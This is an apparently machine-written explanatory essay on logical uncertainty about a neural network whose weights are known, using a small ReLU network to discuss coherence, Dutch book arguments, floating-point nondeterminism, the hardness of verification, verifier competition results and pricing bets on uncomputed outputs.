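# Logical uncertainty about the behavior of a neural network whose weights are known

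## What remains unknown when every weight is known

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed once training ends. The weights and the architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, together determine the network's output on every possible input. Someone who has both therefore has all the information needed to work out the output on a given input, but may still not know what it is because nobody has done the calculation.

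Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. It matters in practice because people have to make decisions about a network after running it on only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive. A developer may want to estimate the probability that a network will give a dangerous answer to a particular request, or the fraction of a billion requests on which it would. Standard probability theory doesn't readily fit this task because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what she knows, which would leave her nothing to estimate.

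### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2)

y = ReLU(h1 − h2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(1.4) is 1.4 and ReLU(−0.2) is 0. The numbers h1 and h2 are called hidden units. The network has six weights: 1 and 0 for h1 (so h1 depends only on x1), 0.6 and 0.8 for h2, and 1 and −1 for y. It is a very small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that alternates matrix multiplication with a simple function applied to each number. Bigger MLPs repeat this pattern with more numbers, and a single layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights. The language models behind chatbots add other operations and have billions of weights, but their weights and architecture determine their functions in the same way.

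A forward pass calculates the network's output on one input. For the input (1, −1), h1 is 1. The sum inside h2 is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so h2 is 0, and y = ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. For the input (1, 1), h1 is again 1, but h2 is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so y = ReLU(1 − 1.4) = 0.

Someone who has the three equations has every fact she needs to tell whether y is above 0.3 for the input (0.37, −0.21), but she still has to do the arithmetic. The sum inside h2 is 0.222 − 0.168 = 0.054, so y is 0.37 − 0.054 = 0.316, and the answer is yes. She was logically uncertain for the few seconds this took. With a hundred billion weights and a question about a trillion inputs, she might never find the answer.

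Reasoning about a network can remove much of the logical uncertainty about its behavior without running it. On the input (−3.7, 12), x1 is negative, so h1 is 0. Because h1 is 0 and h2 can never be negative, y is 0. The same reasoning covers every input with x1 at or below zero, which is half the plane. Much of the subject's interest lies in how far such reasoning can go when the network is large and the answer is less clear-cut.

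### Three sources of ignorance

Someone predicting a network's output may be uncertain in three ways. She may not know which input will arrive. If a user tosses a coin to choose between (1, −1) and (1, 1), the output is equally likely to be 1 or 0, even for a person who has worked out both cases. She may also not know exactly how the machine will execute the calculation, since chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Both are empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about how the world is, which observation can resolve. Finally, she may not know what the function yields on a given input, which is logical uncertainty.

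*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer that runs a known program on an input. An observer may be unsure of the output because a coin toss she did not see decided the input. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, which might be to calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd. Thinking alone can tell her whether the digit is even or odd, but not how the coin fell.

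Digits of pi are the standard example of logical uncertainty because they leave so little room for missing information. Pi is four times the sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 and so on, and this definition, together with the rules of arithmetic, fixes every digit. Yet no known method will reach the 10^100th digit in practice, since 10^100 is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) holds that a reasonable estimator who cannot compute the digit and has no further knowledge about it should assign a 10 percent probability to its being a 7. More facts about circles would not improve this estimate, because the estimator already has the full definition of pi and lacks only the result of a calculation.

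Someone who knows every weight in a network can still be uncertain about its behavior, because she can usually do only some of the calculations that would settle it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a mechanical parallel, in which a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine has one chute where a ball enters and two where it can leave. Ordinary probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not that of someone who has the blueprint and still can't tell where the ball will come out because the machine is too complicated to follow. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an extreme case, in which a reasoner might be certain of the one mathematical description that picks out her universe and still be unsure of most of what it implies.

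One can object that such a person does, in a way, know the answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the danger step by step (the bishop can go here, that leaves two replies, each loses) and no single step would tell the player anything new. The player had all the information but had not put it together, so Schwarz regards the problem as one of access rather than ignorance. This fits the owner of a weight file quite well. The number of multiplications explains why she has not worked out the output, whereas it is hard to explain why a chess player who could combine three facts failed to combine eight. Whether or not she counts as ignorant, she has to act before she has the output, so she still needs a probability for it.

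A blunter objection is that logical uncertainty is nothing special. The LessWrong post *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* describes reasoning about the parity of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10^100) as no more confusing than reasoning about an empirical matter. That seems right for a single bet on one digit, where 0.5 is a sensible probability and most people would readily bet by it. The difficulty is in fitting that 0.5 together with other probabilities under the standard probability axioms.

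### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the idealization that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what she knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who identified it in 1962 in formal theories of knowledge. Probability theory makes the same idealization through its axioms. The first axiom in Dogramaci's (2018) list assigns probability 1 to any logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows that this requirement remains even if that axiom is left out. Suppose a person divides a total confidence of 1 among a set of possibilities, and her confidence in each proposition is the sum of her confidence in the possibilities where it is true. Her confidence in a logical truth must then be 1, because it is true in all of them.

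The standard axioms of probability require certainty in every logical truth, which is a lot to ask. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, imagines a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to determine the status of the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. It is a logical truth, and a four-row table establishes it, so the axioms require her to be certain of it before she starts the table. Pettigrew argues that she is not irrational if she starts out less than certain and grows more confident with each row.

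The idealization also makes it hard to describe learning by calculation. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had recorded at least fifty years earlier. He became more confident in the theory without making any new observation. Conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is usually read as allowing changes only in response to new evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia presents Einstein's case as a problem for it. A finished forward pass raises the same problem, because the owner of the weights learns something she wanted to know without gaining any evidence about the world.

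There are good arguments for keeping the axioms. The best known is the Dutch book argument, in which a person whose probabilities break the axioms accepts a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. If she gives a claim probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one worth $100 if it is false, so she loses $5 either way. The argument applies equally to logical uncertainty. Someone who has not done the calculation might give probability 0.5 to "y is positive on the input (1, 1)" and pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that is true. The output is 0 in every logically possible world, so she is bound to lose her 50 cents. By this argument she is irrational, although she has only bet before calculating. Philosophers have proposed repairs, such as Pettigrew's, which counts as possible any world that the person has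 not yet ruled out.

### Why coherent probabilities are 0 or 1

For calculations one can make the clash exact. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues work with probabilities for the sentences of a formal theory strong enough to describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They call such probabilities coherent if every theorem has probability 1 and if, whenever the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the two. Let f be any calculation that comes to an end, let v be some value, and let φ be the sentence "f outputs v". Then:

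1. If f does output v, the record of its steps is a proof of φ, so φ is a theorem and P(φ) = 1.
2. If f outputs something else, the record of its steps is a proof of not-φ, so P(not-φ) = 1.
3. The sentences φ and not-φ exclude each other and "φ or not-φ" is a theorem, so P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1, and if P(not-φ) = 1 then P(φ) = 0.

Coherence requires probability 1 for any statement that a finite calculation proves, whether or not anyone has carried out the calculation. A forward pass always ends, because the architecture fixes the number of steps, so this requirement covers every question about a network's output on a given input. In the small network, with 0.6 and 0.8 written as 3/5 and 4/5, "y = 0 on the input (1, 1)" is a theorem about fractions, so its coherent probability was 1 even before anyone added 3/5 to 4/5. The same applies to averages. The share of a billion listed inputs on which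 a large network gives a positive output is also the result of a finite calculation, though a longer one. Coherent probabilities can still express doubt about what the network will output tomorrow, but only doubt that comes from the input or the machine.

*Logical Induction* gives a shorter version of this problem, which it traces back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. If A implies B, the laws of probability make B at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since anything implies a mathematical truth. So a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

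Coherence therefore describes the probabilities a reasoner would end up with if she could think forever, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it in *Inductive Coherence*. Running a network is enough to settle a single output, but no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how far from computable these probabilities are. It begins with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, provable or not. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because it would then also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If only provable sentences are required to have probability 1, a formula can define some coherent probabilities, but a computer still cannot calculate them.

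These theorems matter less to a network's owner than the three lines above, because her calculations all end and the obstacle is how much computation they take. The theorems do rule out one shortcut, a general-purpose program that would give coherent probabilities for any mathematical question, including questions about networks. Any method she can use in practice will violate the probability axioms somewhere, so she has to ask which violations do the least harm.

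### Confidence scores and uncertain weights

Logical uncertainty about a network's output is different from a confidence score, which is itself an output. A network that classifies photographs typically gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and people read a score of 0.9 for "cat" as 90 percent confidence that the photograph shows a cat. Before the forward pass, someone who has the weights and the photograph can be logically uncertain whether the score for "cat" will exceed 0.9. Afterwards, they know the score, but whether the photograph shows a cat is still an open empirical question.

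Logical uncertainty differs from Bayesian uncertainty about weights. Training data rarely determine a single set of weights, so some statisticians assign probabilities to many sets and average the predictions. Suppose the last weight in h2 might be either 0.8 or 0.3. On the input (1, 1), 0.8 gives y = 0, while 0.3 gives h2 = 0.9 and so y = 0.1. Someone who is unsure between these outputs for that reason doesn't know which function to use, whereas logical uncertainty can remain after the function has been specified exactly.

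### The order of work

Anyone assigning a probability to an uncomputed output, or judging someone else's figure, should first state the question exactly, specifying the weights, the input or set of inputs, and what counts as a yes. "Will the network misbehave?" has no probability until someone specifies these. The next step is to try to settle the question. Sometimes a single forward pass is feasible, and sometimes a short argument is enough, as it was for every input with x1 at or below zero. If an hour of computing would decide the question, it is better to run the computation than to assign a probability. If the question stays open, they can set a probability from what they know and revise it as calculations finish. When the question is about an average or a rare event over very many inputs, they can also estimate the answer by running the network on some of the inputs or by deducing what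 they can from the weights. They should check their figures against outputs computed later.

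## Writing the question as a mathematical statement and trying to settle it

"What will the network do?" becomes a mathematical question once everything that affects the output has a definite value. For the small network with two inputs, the three equations and the input values were enough. For a language model running on a company's servers, more has to be specified, and if anything is left out, the question can have several answers.

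### Fixing everything the output depends on

The statement has to specify the exact file of weights, since a company can update a model without changing its name. It also has to specify the number format, because computers keep only a limited number of digits, and the order of operations, because they round after almost every step. Suppose a machine drops all digits after the second decimal place, and it runs the small network on the input (0.34, 0.17). It multiplies 0.6 by 0.34 to get 0.204 and keeps 0.20, then multiplies 0.8 by 0.17 to get 0.136 and keeps 0.13. So h2 is 0.33, h1 is 0.34, and y is 0.01, which is positive. If the machine adds the two products before it drops any digits, h2 is 0.34 and y is 0, which is the exact answer and is not positive.

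This toy machine is close to real ones. Many language models run in a format called bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Longer formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

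Language models add a source of chance. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each forward pass gives every possible token a score, and a program then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Above zero, the pick also depends on random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. One can fix the seed, or ask for what share of seeds the reply will contain a given sentence. That share is an average, but it is as definite a mathematical quantity as a single output. At temperature zero, the program always picks the highest-scoring token, so one would expect the same prompt to give the same text every time.

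In practice, a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), they got 80 different replies. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

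The blog entry *11th September 2025* quotes the lab's researchers, who traced the variation to batching. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the software splits up long sums. The usual explanation had been rounding combined with chips that finish parallel work in an unpredictable order. The researchers agreed about the rounding but found that a typical forward pass contains no step where the order of finishing matters. The lab's engineers rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 percent.

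Someone predicting the reply has empirical uncertainty about the batch, because it depends on what other customers send at that moment. She can specify the batch in her statement, or make the statement about software that gives the same result for every batch. Otherwise, her probability has to account for uncertainty about the other customers' requests as well as about the network.

For an agent, which is a model that issues commands and reads the results before issuing more, the statement must also include the replies to its commands, because each reply affects what the agent does next. A recording of an earlier session supplies these replies only until the agent issues a command that isn't in the recording. A program that simulates the environment supplies a reply to every command, so the agent and the simulator together form one larger calculation with a definite result.

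*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a yearly contest handles rounding. Contestants write verifiers, programs that prove statements about networks or find counterexamples, which are inputs for which the statements are false. Many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but the organizers check a counterexample by running the network with ordinary rounding. In earlier years they let a counterexample miss the stated limits by a small tolerance. This changed the question, so one verifier could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers specified the exact software version for the check and required inputs to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the limits by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn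 another verifier's proof.

### What each form of question costs

Once the statement is exact, the cost of settling it depends mostly on its form.

| Form | Example | Work for an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Is y above 0.3 on the input (0.37, −0.21)? | One forward pass |
| Average | On what share of a billion listed requests does the model refuse? | One forward pass per input, unless the weights allow a shortcut |
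| Search | Does any input between −1 and 1 make h1 − h2 less than −1? | No known method is fast for every network |
| Unbounded run | Will this agent ever delete a backup? | No method works for every agent |

A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or one per weight for each token in a language model. Even with a hundred billion weights, a data center can compute a single reply in seconds or minutes. Questions about one input therefore take little compute to answer, and logical uncertainty about them rarely lasts unless the input is very long or the person asking lacks the hardware.

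Computing an exact average this way requires running the network once for every input. That may be feasible for a billion inputs, but a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 10^30, which is too many to run. Sampling, or running the network on randomly drawn inputs, gives an approximate average with a small fraction of the computation.

Many questions about safety are search questions, such as whether a network will ever give a particular output. A single input that produces the output proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check it with a forward pass, but running the network on a trillion other inputs can't prove that the answer is no, because an untested input might still produce it.

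Questions about runs with no step limit are even harder to settle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. An agent that follows instructions reliably and can write to an unlimited file could carry out any program, so Turing's theorem also applies to whether such an agent will ever take a given action. Real disks are limited, so a deterministic agent in a closed simulation must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so waiting for a repeat is impractical. Limiting the number of steps makes the question a finite calculation. For example, running a given simulator for 10,000 steps shows whether the agent will delete a backup in that time.

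### Why the search question is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that the search question for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is still unknown, and is called the P versus NP question.

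To prove such a result, one takes a problem that is already on the list and translates it into questions about networks. The usual choice is 3-SAT. It starts from true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The following version of the translation uses one layer of hidden units:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
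2. Each clause becomes a hidden unit. For "a or b or not c" it is ReLU(c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only way to break the clause, and 0 otherwise.
3. Inputs such as 0.5 would allow cheating, since setting a, b and c to 0.5 also makes this unit 0. So the network adds a − ReLU(2a − 1) for the variable a, and the same for the others. This quantity rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, so it vanishes only when a is exactly 0 or 1.
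4. The output is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and break no clause.

Some input then brings the output down to 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. A method that could always tell quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. Computing exact averages is also hard. In this network, the share of 0-or-1 inputs that give an output of 0 is the share of assignments that solve the formula, so computing it means counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

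Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, examine where the difficulty comes from. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and its output is a simple linear function within each one, so one can settle a search question by checking each region in turn. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden units per layer, the number of regions can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. For 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units (two layers, as they count), that is 100^10, or 10^20. They also show that accepting a rough answer doesn't help in general, because approximating a network's maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The problem can be this hard even for a network with a single input, if it has enough layers.

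These results are about the hardest networks of a given kind, so they don't show whether a particular trained network is hard. Chatbots, for example, are not trained to encode 3-SAT formulas. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) is evidence that the hard cases don't depend on delicately chosen weights that a little noise would spoil. Still, many individual questions are easy. For the small network, a short argument settled every input with x1 at or below zero.

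### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Proving that a problem is NP-complete doesn't establish how slow the best method has to be. For more than two decades, researchers who wanted a figure have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A strong form, SETH, is the conjecture that the savings over trying all 2^n assignments shrink toward zero as the clauses get longer.

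In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For any fixed clause length, the new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis and its strong form are both false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms also count solutions, so they are relevant to computing exact averages as well as to search.

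The result of Katz and colleagues still holds, because they proved it by translating one problem into another, without assuming anything about running times. P versus NP also remains open, since the new running time is still far above any fixed power of n. An algebraic analogue of P versus NP, long regarded as a warm-up for it, has since been settled. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23 that VP differs from VNP, as most researchers had expected.

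Claims that no method can do much better than a given one have lost their support if they assumed either hypothesis. One such claim is directly about networks. Froese and colleagues had argued, assuming ETH, that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. This may still be true because, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. But a lower bound for a network problem in a paper from before October 2026 may assume either hypothesis, so its assumptions need checking. Froese and colleagues' other results, such as the NP-hardness of approximating the maximum, don't depend on ETH.

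No verifier has become faster as a result. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The speedup also doesn't automatically carry over to other NP problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic would also add variables for the digits of every intermediate sum, so the speedup may not help there either.

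### Bounds that hold for every input

A search question can still have a cheap answer if someone can bound the output for all inputs at once. Suppose the owner of the small network wants to know how low h1 − h2 can go when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, replaces each number by a range and works through the network:

- x1 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.
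- 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2 lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.4.
- h1 − h2 is therefore at least 0 − 1.4 = −1.4.

This calculation took hardly more work than a forward pass, and it covers infinitely many inputs. But its lower bound of −1.4 is too low, because the true minimum is −0.8, at the input (0, 1). To reach −1.4, h1 would have to be 0 while h2 is 1.4, but h2 reaches 1.4 only when x1 is 1, and then h1 is also 1. The bound is loose because the intervals give the range of each hidden unit separately and don't capture that both units depend on x1. In a deep network, this kind of information is lost at every layer, and the final range can become too wide to be useful.

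Better methods keep track of the shared inputs by bounding each hidden unit with a linear function of them. When 0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2 lies between −1.4 and 1.4, h2 is at most half that sum plus 0.7, or 0.3 x1 + 0.4 x2 + 0.7. And h1 is at least a·x1 for any slope a between 0 and 1. So h1 − h2 is at least (a − 0.3) x1 − 0.4 x2 − 0.7. With a = 0 the bound is −1.4 again, but with a = 0.3 the x1 terms cancel and the bound improves to −1.1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, carries linear bounds like these through the whole network and adjusts the slopes to make the result as tight as possible.

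When the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Suppose the owner wants to prove that h1 − h2 never falls below −1, using only intervals and halving the range of x1 wherever the bound isn't good enough. The bound over the whole range is −1.4, so she splits the range at 0. Between −1 and 0 the bound is −0.8, which is enough. Between 0 and 1 it is still −1.4, so she splits again at 0.5. The upper part gives −0.9, but the lower part gives −1.1, so she splits the lower part at 0.25 and gets −0.95 and −0.85. The four remaining pieces cover every input, so she has proved the statement after computing seven bounds.

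The closer the claimed bound is to the true minimum, the longer this proof becomes. If she cuts the range from 0 to 1 into k equal pieces, the worst piece gives a bound of −0.8 − 0.6/k. Six pieces are enough to prove −0.9. Proving −0.81 takes 60, and no number of pieces proves −0.8. She can prove −0.8 by considering three cases instead. If x1 is negative, the bound is already −0.8. If x1 is positive and h2 is 0, then h1 − h2 can't be negative. If both hidden units are positive, h1 − h2 is 0.4 x1 − 0.8 x2, which is at least −0.8. Verifiers also split into cases by whether each hidden unit is on or off. With 1,000 undecided units there could be 2^1000 cases, so success depends on bounds good enough to settle most of them early.

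### What verifiers can settle in practice

The competition gives a fair picture of how far this goes. Eleven teams submitted verifiers in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A typical question is whether an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel may change by a small amount. As Ladner and colleagues report, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five groups of questions show how much the difficulty varies:

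| Task | Kind of network | Weights | Free inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generation | Convolutional or vision transformer | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Digits and small photographs | Fully connected | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
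| Photographs in 100 classes | Convolutional | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine whether a verifier can settle questions about it. The image generators have up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs can vary, and the verifier settled all but one of the questions about them. Verification has also become faster on older problems. When researchers first tried to verify the collision-avoidance networks, some questions took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question.

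These figures depend on which questions people chose to enter, and the organizers want questions that today's tools can almost answer. Konstantin Kaulen contributed a deliberately hard set, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of its 60 questions. The networks in that set were trained to be easier to verify, which usually lowers their accuracy. One of them labels 57 percent of its test photographs correctly, and verifiers can guarantee the right label under small changes to the image for 35 percent of the photographs.

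The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a large language model. For the contest's questions about text, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers examine only a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, that takes the list as input. So a proof about everything a chatbot might say isn't feasible for now, but one about a small component of the system may be.

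Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. To catch such errors, Edoardo Manino supplied 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers, using much the same translation as the one above. The scoring discourages guessing by giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one, so answering raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. A sensible owner treats "verified" as very strong evidence but still assigns a small probability to the verifier being wrong. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

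### Proofs about average performance

An owner may care more about how often the network is right than about how it does on the worst input. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof needs a step for every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked how much shorter a proof could be if it used an understanding of how the network works.

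"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) trained to pick out the largest of a few numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million. The networks solve the task by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it. Knowing this, one can check how a network treats small combinations of numbers and infer a guaranteed minimum accuracy for whole sequences. There are only 262,144 possible triples, so a proof that checks each triple is far shorter than one that checks every input.

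Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each a program that takes the weights and returns an accuracy the network is certain to reach. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy, and at a given length, a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed a higher one. They identified unstructured error as the obstacle. An explanation never matches the weights perfectly, and a proof has to assume that all the small mismatches push in the worst possible direction at once. These worst-case errors accumulate from one step to the next, as the intervals did in the small network, even though most of the mismatches probably cancel in reality.

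In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tried, with mixed success, to prove the accuracy of networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. The speedup is modest, even though people understand these networks unusually well. A useful guarantee of this kind would be much harder to get for a large language model, whose workings people understand only in part.

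### When a probability is needed

The owner needs a probability when a definite answer would take more money, computing or time than her decision allows. Before choosing questions for the contest, Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994 of them. An owner with the same verifier and limit would have had an answer to 95 percent of these questions and needed a probability for the rest. With a limit of ten seconds, she would have needed probabilities for more questions, but that limit might be reasonable if a wrong decision would do her very little harm.

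Even an unfinished attempt narrows the range of possible answers. Suppose she asks how low h1 − h2 can go and has time only for the linear bound and one forward pass on the input (0, 1). She then knows that the minimum is at least −1.1 and at most −0.8, so she assigns probability 0 to any value outside that range and is uncertain only about where in it the minimum lies.

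## What a probability for an uncomputed output means

Someone who has a network's weights but can't finish computing its output on a given input may still assign a 75 percent probability to that output being positive. This probability must describe her situation rather than the network, because the output either is positive or isn't. It might be what she should pay for a bet on a positive output, how often calculations like this one come out positive, or how strongly the arguments she has found support a positive answer. The figure alone doesn't show which is meant, and these interpretations can give quite different numbers.

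### Betting on a calculation

Leonard Savage, a statistician who did much to base probability theory on a person's preferences among bets, described a problem with the theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

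The small network from the first section allows the same kind of bet. Its equations are h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(0.6 x1 + 0.8 x2) and y = ReLU(h1 − h2). Suppose a ticket pays $1 if y is positive on the input (0.93, 0.47), and its owner has no time to compute y. A colleague has run the network on the 100 two-decimal inputs from (0.90, 0.40) to (0.99, 0.49) and tells her only that 75 of them gave a positive output. She prices the ticket at 75 cents.

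I. J. Good called numbers like this dynamic probabilities, because they can change through thought alone. In one of his examples, a chess player can see the whole position, but her estimate of the probability that White will win changes as she looks further ahead. Good wanted a theory of rationality that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, and he was willing to relax the axioms for reasoners with limited time. On this view, the owner can reasonably stop at a price of 75 cents if it is consistent with her other probabilities as far as she has been able to check.

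### A bookmaker with a faster computer

According to the Dutch book argument, her price is irrational if someone can use it to make her lose for certain. The argument takes a fair price to be one at which she will either buy or sell. A bookmaker with a calculator can then proceed as follows:

1. He runs the forward pass. h1 is 0.93 and h2 is 0.558 + 0.376 = 0.934, so y is 0.
2. He sells her the ticket for 75 cents and never has to pay out.
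3. If y had been positive, he would have bought the ticket from her for 75 cents and collected $1.

The bookmaker profits at every price except 0, the coherent price. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), crediting the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookmaker can profit this way whenever he knows one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe.

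This argument seems to prove too much, because a bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can also beat a bettor who hasn't, and nobody concludes that the bettor's price of 50 cents was irrational. A defender can reply that the coin might have landed the other way, whereas 0.934 could never have been less than 0.93. This is true, but the owner can't use the difference without doing the calculation.

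A fairer test lets the bookmaker use only calculations that she has done too. He then doesn't know which side of the ticket to take, so he can't guarantee a profit from her 75-cent price alone. He can still do so if her prices are inconsistent. Suppose she prices a second ticket, on "h1 is greater than h2", at 60 cents. The third equation makes y positive exactly when h1 is greater than h2, so both tickets always pay the same amount. He buys the second ticket from her for 60 cents, sells her the first for 75, and keeps 15 cents whatever the output is.

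A third ticket, on "x2 is less than half of x1", would allow the same trade at a price of 60 cents, but seeing this takes a few lines of algebra. When both inputs are positive, h1 − h2 is 0.4 x1 − 0.8 x2, which is above zero when x2 is less than half of x1. A bookmaker who hasn't done the algebra can't tell that the trade is safe. One who has done it can also settle the bet, since 0.47 is more than half of 0.93. The axiom violations that take little work to find expose a limited bettor most, so it makes sense to remove those first.

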